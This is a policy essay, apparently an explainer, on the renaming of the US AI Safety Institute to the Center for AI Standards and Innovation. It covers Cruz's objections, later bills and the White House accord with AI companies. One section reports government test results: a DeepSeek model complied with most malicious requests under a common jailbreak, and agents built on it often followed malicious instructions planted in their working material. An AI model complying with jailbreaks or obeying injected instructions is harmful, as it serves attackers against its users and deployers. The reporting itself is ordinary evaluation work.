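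Cruz's language was still in use the following year. In March 2026, Trump's nominee to lead NIST, Arvind Raman, affirmed that he would return the agency "to its apolitical mission" and make sure it did not spread left-wing ideology "under the guise of 'safety'", according to Nextgov's *NIST director nominee commits to support AI standards-setting, manufacturing* (2026).

Such phrases are poor evidence of who persuaded whom, because Republicans were drawing on a shared vocabulary and the dates do not always fit the idea that the administration took them from Cruz. On his first day in office, Trump signed an order that accused Biden's officials of restricting speech "under the guise of" fighting misinformation. In June, Lutnick wrote of censorship "under the guise of national security." In October, Cruz told his hearing on jawboning that officials had acted "under the guise of 'safety' or 'national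 security.'"

### Why the administration renamed the institute and kept it

Trump's campaign promise to repeal Biden's AI executive order explains why the administration wanted to distance itself from Biden's AI policy. But Trump kept that promise on January 20, and it did not require him to rename an office that the order had never named. The promise also cannot explain why he kept the office, since closing it would have been an easier way to break with Biden.

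Budget cuts don't explain the renaming. They could explain a smaller institute or none at all, but a new name saves no money, and Lutnick gave the center more to do. Probationary status depends on when a person was hired, not on what they work on, so the institute would have been vulnerable to staff cuts even if nobody had objected to it.

The influence of Vance and the White House advisers better explains why the institute's name lost the word "safety". Vance had said publicly in February that the administration preferred to talk about opportunity, which made a federal office called the AI Safety Institute an obvious embarrassment. Lutnick wrote that he was acting under Trump's direction, which is consistent with a decision by the White House. But officials often use that phrase as a courtesy, and it does not show who proposed the change.

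The testing probably survived mainly because of people who wanted something from it. The largest AI developers had asked Congress in 2024 to make the institute permanent. No public record shows that any company asked for the new name, but companies had supported having a single contact for testing, which Lutnick offered.

China gave the administration another reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that alarmed investors and politicians, and Trump called it "a wake-up call" for American technology companies. At Lutnick's hearing that week, Cantwell said a leading American company had lost $600 billion in value overnight. An administration worried about Chinese AI needed people who could examine and test the models, and the institute already had some. This would explain the new tasks on foreign systems, which do not correspond to anything in Cruz's objections.

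The institute would likely have lost its name even if Cruz had never mentioned it. Trump would still have revoked Biden's order, Vance would probably still have given his speech, and officials would still have searched NIST's documents for references to diversity and climate change. But Cruz, Jordan and many others had helped make a broader Republican argument about censorship. Without that argument, Lutnick would have had less reason to announce a technical reorganization as a victory over censors, and the White House might not have told NIST to remove misinformation from its framework.

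Republicans who supported the institute had also wanted to drop the word "safety." Obernolte's 2024 bill would have created a "Center for AI Advancement and Reliability" at NIST, and Young had offered to rename the institute. Lutnick's choice of name follows the same pattern as Obernolte's, so the renaming was partly a compromise that the institute's supporters had already proposed.

Cruz may have influenced the outcome most by helping to keep the Senate bill out of larger legislation in December 2024. If Congress had passed the bill, the institute's main tasks would have been written into law, and Lutnick would have needed another law to replace them. Because the bill failed, he could change the institute's name and mission with a press release.

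## Do the objections still apply to the renamed center?

The objection about speech applies more strongly to the center than it did to the institute, because the center has published scores for how often AI models repeat political claims. The objection that Congress never approved the office now matters much less to House Republicans, who joined a unanimous committee vote in June 2026 to put the center into law. Cruz was negotiating a bill on catastrophic AI risks by that fall, but Congress had passed no law on the center or on frontier AI by late November 2026.

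### Free speech in Cruz's framework and Hageman's bill

Cruz released a legislative framework for AI in September 2025, three months after the renaming. In prepared remarks published by the Senate Commerce Committee, he listed five aims: faster permits and more freedom for entrepreneurs, free speech, an end to conflicting state AI rules, action against AI-enabled fraud, and the defense of human dignity. On speech, he stressed "attempts by foreign governments to censor Americans". He didn't mention NIST or the center, although he had pressed a Commerce Department nominee about NIST's "Trojan horse social policy" in May. The subject was no longer near the top of his list, but he had not dropped it. In an October report on CISA, his staff asked Congress to keep the center from curtailing speech.

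The SANDBOX Act, the bill that came with the framework, would let a company that develops or uses AI ask the government to waive or modify a federal regulation for two years. The company would have to sign an agreement making it responsible for reducing risks to health and consumers. Cruz stressed this was no "free pass", because companies would still have to obey the same laws as everyone else.

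The bill is in tension with his worries about jawboning, because it would give officials leverage that NIST never had. A company that wants a waiver may hesitate to let its chatbot give answers that would annoy the official who can grant or refuse it.

Representative Harriet Hageman proposed a remedy aimed more directly at censorship. In a July 2026 opinion piece, she wrote that her Preventing AI Censorship Act would let people sue federal employees who use AI to violate their free speech rights. The act builds on another of her bills, which would allow such lawsuits whether or not the employee used AI.

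As she describes it, the bill deals mainly with officials who use AI to find and suppress what people write. Someone might be able to sue an official who used AI to find posts criticizing a vaccine policy and then had them taken down. It is less clear that anyone could sue an official who told a developer to change its chatbot's answers, because that official would be influencing an AI system rather than using one. The jawboning bill by Cruz and Ron Wyden covers that case better.

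Hageman also quoted the House Republicans' December 2024 report, which complained that AI companies had "raced to comply" with the Biden administration, "even allowing the government to inspect new AI models" before release. This describes voluntary testing of the kind the institute did with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Lutnick kept as one of the center's main jobs. If letting officials see a model early was a step toward censorship in 2024, the same objection applied to the center in 2026, but Hageman blamed only the previous administration.

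### The order on "woke AI"

On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It tells federal agencies to buy large language models, the systems behind chatbots, only if they meet two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should give accurate answers, put historical and scientific accuracy first, and admit when the evidence is uncertain. Under "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

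The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models must not favor. It cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. Contracts must include the two principles, and if an agency ends a contract because the vendor broke them, the vendor may have to pay for shutting the system down. The White House budget office issued detailed guidance to agencies that December.

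Trump's order is hard to reconcile with the view that government should not judge what models say. Someone in an agency has to decide whether an answer about race, sex or history is neutral, and reasonable people will disagree about that as much as they do about misinformation. Companies could ignore the Generative AI Profile's suggestion to filter out "false" content without penalty, but they can lose a contract for breaking the terms of the order.

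The administration's defense is that the government is acting as a customer. The order says that Washington should hesitate to regulate what AI models do in the private market but has a duty not to buy models that sacrifice accuracy to an ideology. This is a serious defense, since an agency that buys software to summarize benefit claims may insist that the summaries be accurate, and no vendor has a right to the government's business. The order also lets vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing judgments they have built in, for example by publishing the standing instructions they give the model.

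Its weakness is that a requirement for federal purchases can also affect everyone else. In 2013 the Supreme Court considered a law that made groups receiving federal money to fight AIDS abroad adopt a policy against prostitution. The Court held that the government may set the terms of a program it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside it. A developer could keep the requirement confined to federal work by selling agencies a separate version of its model. But suppose that version would cost $10 million to build and test, and the federal contract would bring in $8 million. The company would then either give up the contract or change the model it sells to everyone. If it changed the model, ordinary users would get different answers because of a rule about federal purchasing.

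The order weakens the broader Republican case against the institute, because the administration was willing to relax the principle behind that case for its own purposes. But the order is not evidence that the center polices speech, since Trump did not give the center a role in enforcing it.

### Testing Chinese models for propaganda

On September 30, 2025, the center published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Most of the tests continued the institute's work on hacking, software and safeguards. When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow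 malicious instructions planted in the material they were working on.

In a new test for propaganda, the testers asked about subjects on which the Chinese Communist Party has an official position, and looked for answers that repeated claims from that position which they considered inaccurate or misleading. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many such claims as the American ones. This ratio does not show how common the problem was, since it could mean 4 answers in 100 instead of 1, or 80 instead of 20. A later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that it censored its answers heavily in Chinese but much less in English.

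In July 2025 the White House told NIST to take misinformation out of its AI framework. Two months later, a NIST office was grading models on "inaccurate and misleading" statements about politics, wording that closely matches the Generative AI Profile's definition of misinformation. To grade them, the testers had to decide which statements about China were misleading, the same kind of decision that Cruz didn't want NIST to make about American politics.

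There are good reasons to treat Chinese propaganda differently. Chinese rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so the testers were looking for the effects of a known censorship policy, not for opinions they disliked. An American company choosing a model for its customer service may also want to know if the model repeats a foreign government's claims. And the center published its findings without telling anyone to remove anything, and government scientists may report that a model is unreliable just as they may report that a bridge is.

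However, that last argument is also a defense of the institute. If officials may measure a model's political content and publish the results, NIST's voluntary advice on bias and misinformation was acceptable too, however badly it was written. If voluntary advice from a federal office threatens free speech, a federal score for political accuracy threatens it at least as much. Republicans can defend a rule against threats, like the one in the Cruz–Wyden bill, and apply it to both administrations, but they can't easily defend a rule against judging what models say while keeping the propaganda tests.

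Congress could adopt a narrower rule that lets the center test for propaganda ordered by a foreign government but forbids it to grade models on domestic politics. That would allow the DeepSeek evaluation but stop a later director from running the same test on, say, claims about elections. The test would be easy to adapt, since a tester would only need to replace one list of official claims with another.

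The evaluations also bear on the argument about incumbents. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI offer startups open-weight alternatives to American models, and even a correct federal warning about them could send business to OpenAI and Anthropic. The safeguards results matter more here than the propaganda results, because a startup selling accounting software has more reason to worry about hijacked agents than about its model's answers on Taiwan.

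### A bill to make the center permanent

In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved Jay Obernolte's AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, Roll Call reported, so no Republican on the committee voted against writing Biden's former institute into law. The bill would rename the office again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "standards" with "security" and keeping the initials CAISI.

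According to a House Science Committee summary, the center would evaluate AI risks to national and economic security, work with companies on voluntary testing, and support voluntary standards. The table lists these terms beside the 2024 objections.

| Objection in 2024 | What H.R. 9363 would do | How far it answers the objection |
|---|---|---|
| The institute had no basis in a law passed by Congress | Establish the center by law | Fully, if the bill passes |
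| NIST's advice would turn into regulation | Prohibit the center from regulating, making rules or enforcing them | Partly, because other agencies could still adopt its tests |
| "Safety" covered misinformation and bias | Direct the center to national and economic security | Partly, because the summary mentions no ban on work on speech |
| The institute would serve large AI companies | Strengthen voluntary cooperation with industry | Hardly at all |

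The prohibition on regulating is a smaller concession than it looks, because the 2024 Senate bill would also have denied the institute's director any new enforcement powers, and Cruz opposed it anyway. The larger change since 2024 is who runs the office. Republicans were now voting to make permanent a center that Trump's Commerce Department had renamed and was using to test Chinese models.

They had also become more willing to spend money on it. Obernolte's 2024 bill would have provided $10 million for the proposed center. H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2032, or $120 million in total. Obernolte called this "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew how much the center needed. He also withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many technical experts it could hire.

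Brian Babin of Texas, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported more money but did not want the amount to "undermine future progress on the bill". That suggests he expected some resistance on the House floor. Congress had given the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, so even the lower figure would have doubled its budget.

Two other bills approved that day show how much attitudes had changed. One directs NIST to support research on detecting AI-generated content and voluntary standards for labeling it. NIST had deleted similar work from its consortium agreement in March 2025, under the same president. The other creates a voluntary NIST program for reporting flaws in AI systems. NIST would run it in consultation with CISA, the cybersecurity agency that Cruz's staff had accused of censorship less than a year earlier. No Republican on the committee voted against either bill.

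### The removal of Collin Burns

The center was unstable both because it lacked a statute and because its leadership changed. In April 2026, two months before the committee voted, Collin Burns was removed as head of the center. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano, whose appointment to the institute two years earlier drew complaints.

Whether the removal reflects the 2024 objections depends on the reason for it. If officials distrusted Burns because of his links to AI companies, they were acting on Cruz's worry about people who move between the industry and the government. If they disliked his views on AI risk, the removal more closely resembles the NIST staff's reported complaint about Christiano, which concerned ideas rather than money. If the dispute was over who gets to choose the director, it had little to do with either objection.

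H.R. 9363 might not have protected Burns. Authorization stops an administration from abolishing an office, but the administration can usually still replace the head of an office inside an agency unless Congress sets a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal. Even with a permanent legal basis, a center that changed directors every few months would struggle to keep the trust of companies that show it unreleased models.

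### Cruz and Warner's safety bill

On September 29, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act by unanimous consent. The bill matched Cruz's 2024 warnings much better than the institute had, and he objected. A request for unanimous consent fails if any senator objects, as Belmore (2026) explains in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*.

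Warner wanted to create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable technical standards and security controls. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers of frontier models would also have to:

- give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before its release;
- put safety plans in place;
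- report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security.

A company that wanted to release a model on April 15 would therefore have to hand it over by March 1. The wait would be a nuisance for a large developer with older models on sale. A startup that spends $2 million a month and has nothing else to sell would spend about $3 million in that time, although few startups build frontier models.

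On the Senate floor, Cruz said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". This continues his 2024 complaint about "unelected bureaucrats" overseeing AI developers, which fairly describes this proposal. Federal judges are not elected either, but they have to hear both sides and give reasons for rulings that a company can appeal. Informal pressure, which Cruz feared most from officials, is much harder to apply through a public court case. The drawback is that courts are slow, and a dispute about a dangerous model might not be settled until it was too late for stopping the release to help.

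He also repeated that the United States was in an economic and ideological race with China, and that any federal standards "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". In the remarks that Roll Call reported, he did not argue that the bill would lead to censorship or protect incumbents. His silence about incumbents is surprising, because a compulsory waiting period is a far clearer barrier to competition than anything the institute did.

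Cruz also objected to the procedure, saying that Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner" and that a good bill had to involve both parties. He had a point, because Warner was asking the Senate to pass an unnumbered bill that day without a recorded vote. But as chairman of the Commerce Committee, Cruz had more influence than almost anyone over whether AI bills got a slower and more open hearing.

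Warner's supporters argued that voluntary measures would not be enough. His cosponsor Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would really regulate themselves instead of maximizing their value. Schatz thought these rich incumbents would resist rules, whereas Cruz had warned in 2024 that incumbents would welcome them.

### The Senate talks

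In 2024 Cruz called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical". He later told the Senate that he shared concerns about AI safety and was working on a bill about catastrophic AI risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune and Klobuchar had written an earlier bill on risk assessments for "critical-impact" AI, which the Commerce Committee approved in July 2024.

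Press reports from earlier that month appear to describe the same talks. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that senators were considering a "duty of care", which would legally require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm, and might let the commerce secretary demand proof of compliance. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that negotiators also wanted a federal power to block unsafe models and that the draft would override state AI laws.

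The last provision probably explains much of Cruz's interest. He had tried for a year to replace state AI laws with one national approach. Democrats were unlikely to give up the state laws for nothing, and he could offer them a federal safety duty in return.

Such a law would revive Cruz's old fear that NIST's voluntary standards would become regulation. If the commerce secretary can demand proof of reasonable steps, a developer will want results from a test the secretary already trusts, and the department's own testing office is the obvious source. The center's tests could become hard to avoid while remaining officially voluntary. Cruz treated that possibility as a reason to oppose the institute in 2024, but it was a likely side effect of the kind of bill he was discussing two years later.

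Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported on September 11 that senators disagreed about how far to go. By the morning of Warner's attempt, the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Cruz said that the committee could not take up a bill before the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress, and that he was "frustrated by that."

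Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) noted that Trump's opposition to regulation made agreement harder. Not all Republicans shared that opposition. In a newspaper article published the day Cruz blocked Warner, Josh Hawley of Missouri cited national security in calling for mandatory testing of models before release. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that he had already been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Hawley went well beyond the Republicans who backed the institute in 2024, since they had defended it because its tests were voluntary.

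### Trump's accord with the AI companies

Later on September 29, the White House released a voluntary agreement called the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), Trump published it as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it.

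According to the text, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and "robust internal controls", including some to monitor what models can do. The signers wrote that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps" in law or regulation.

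Trump and his allies presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vance praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, called the commitments a statement of principles "on behalf of the industry". Trump told a reporter that the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves "because they're outstanding people".

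Cruz's 2024 account of capture fits this event fairly well. The executives at the White House that day ran some of the largest companies in the world, and the document they signed raised the possibility of turning its terms into law.

The accord did not by itself put any startup at a disadvantage, because it placed no obligations on companies that had not signed it. The risk is that Congress could later require every developer to pay for independent audits. The six signers would already have them, and smaller companies would face a new fixed cost. An exemption like the one for smaller companies in California's SB 53 would remove most of that problem.

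Free-market opinion was friendlier to the accord than it had been to the institute. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation, but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The accord may have been better received partly because the companies promised to check themselves and hire outside auditors, so no government office had to grow. Yet the institute's testing agreements were also voluntary. Developers did not pay the government scientists who tested models under those agreements, so the scientists had less reason to be lenient than auditors who depend on developers for fees.

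### After the November elections

Congress still had no agreed bill after the midterm elections on November 3. In *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights*, which draws on reporting by The New York Times, Faisal (2026) blamed committees competing to lead on AI. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who sponsored the 2024 bill to authorize the institute, wrote to the candidates for Senate majority leader on November 19, urging them to put AI safety on their agenda from the first day.

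Obernolte was by then working on a broader proposal than H.R. 9363. Earlier in the year, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had drafted a framework that would put the center into law, override many state AI laws and add safety provisions for frontier models. Their revised outline, called the FRONTIER Act, would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

Combining these measures could help the center by giving lawmakers who care mostly about state laws a reason to vote for it. It could also delay the center, because H.R. 9363 had unanimous support in committee, while the fight over state laws had divided Congress for more than a year. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before the new session opens in January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.
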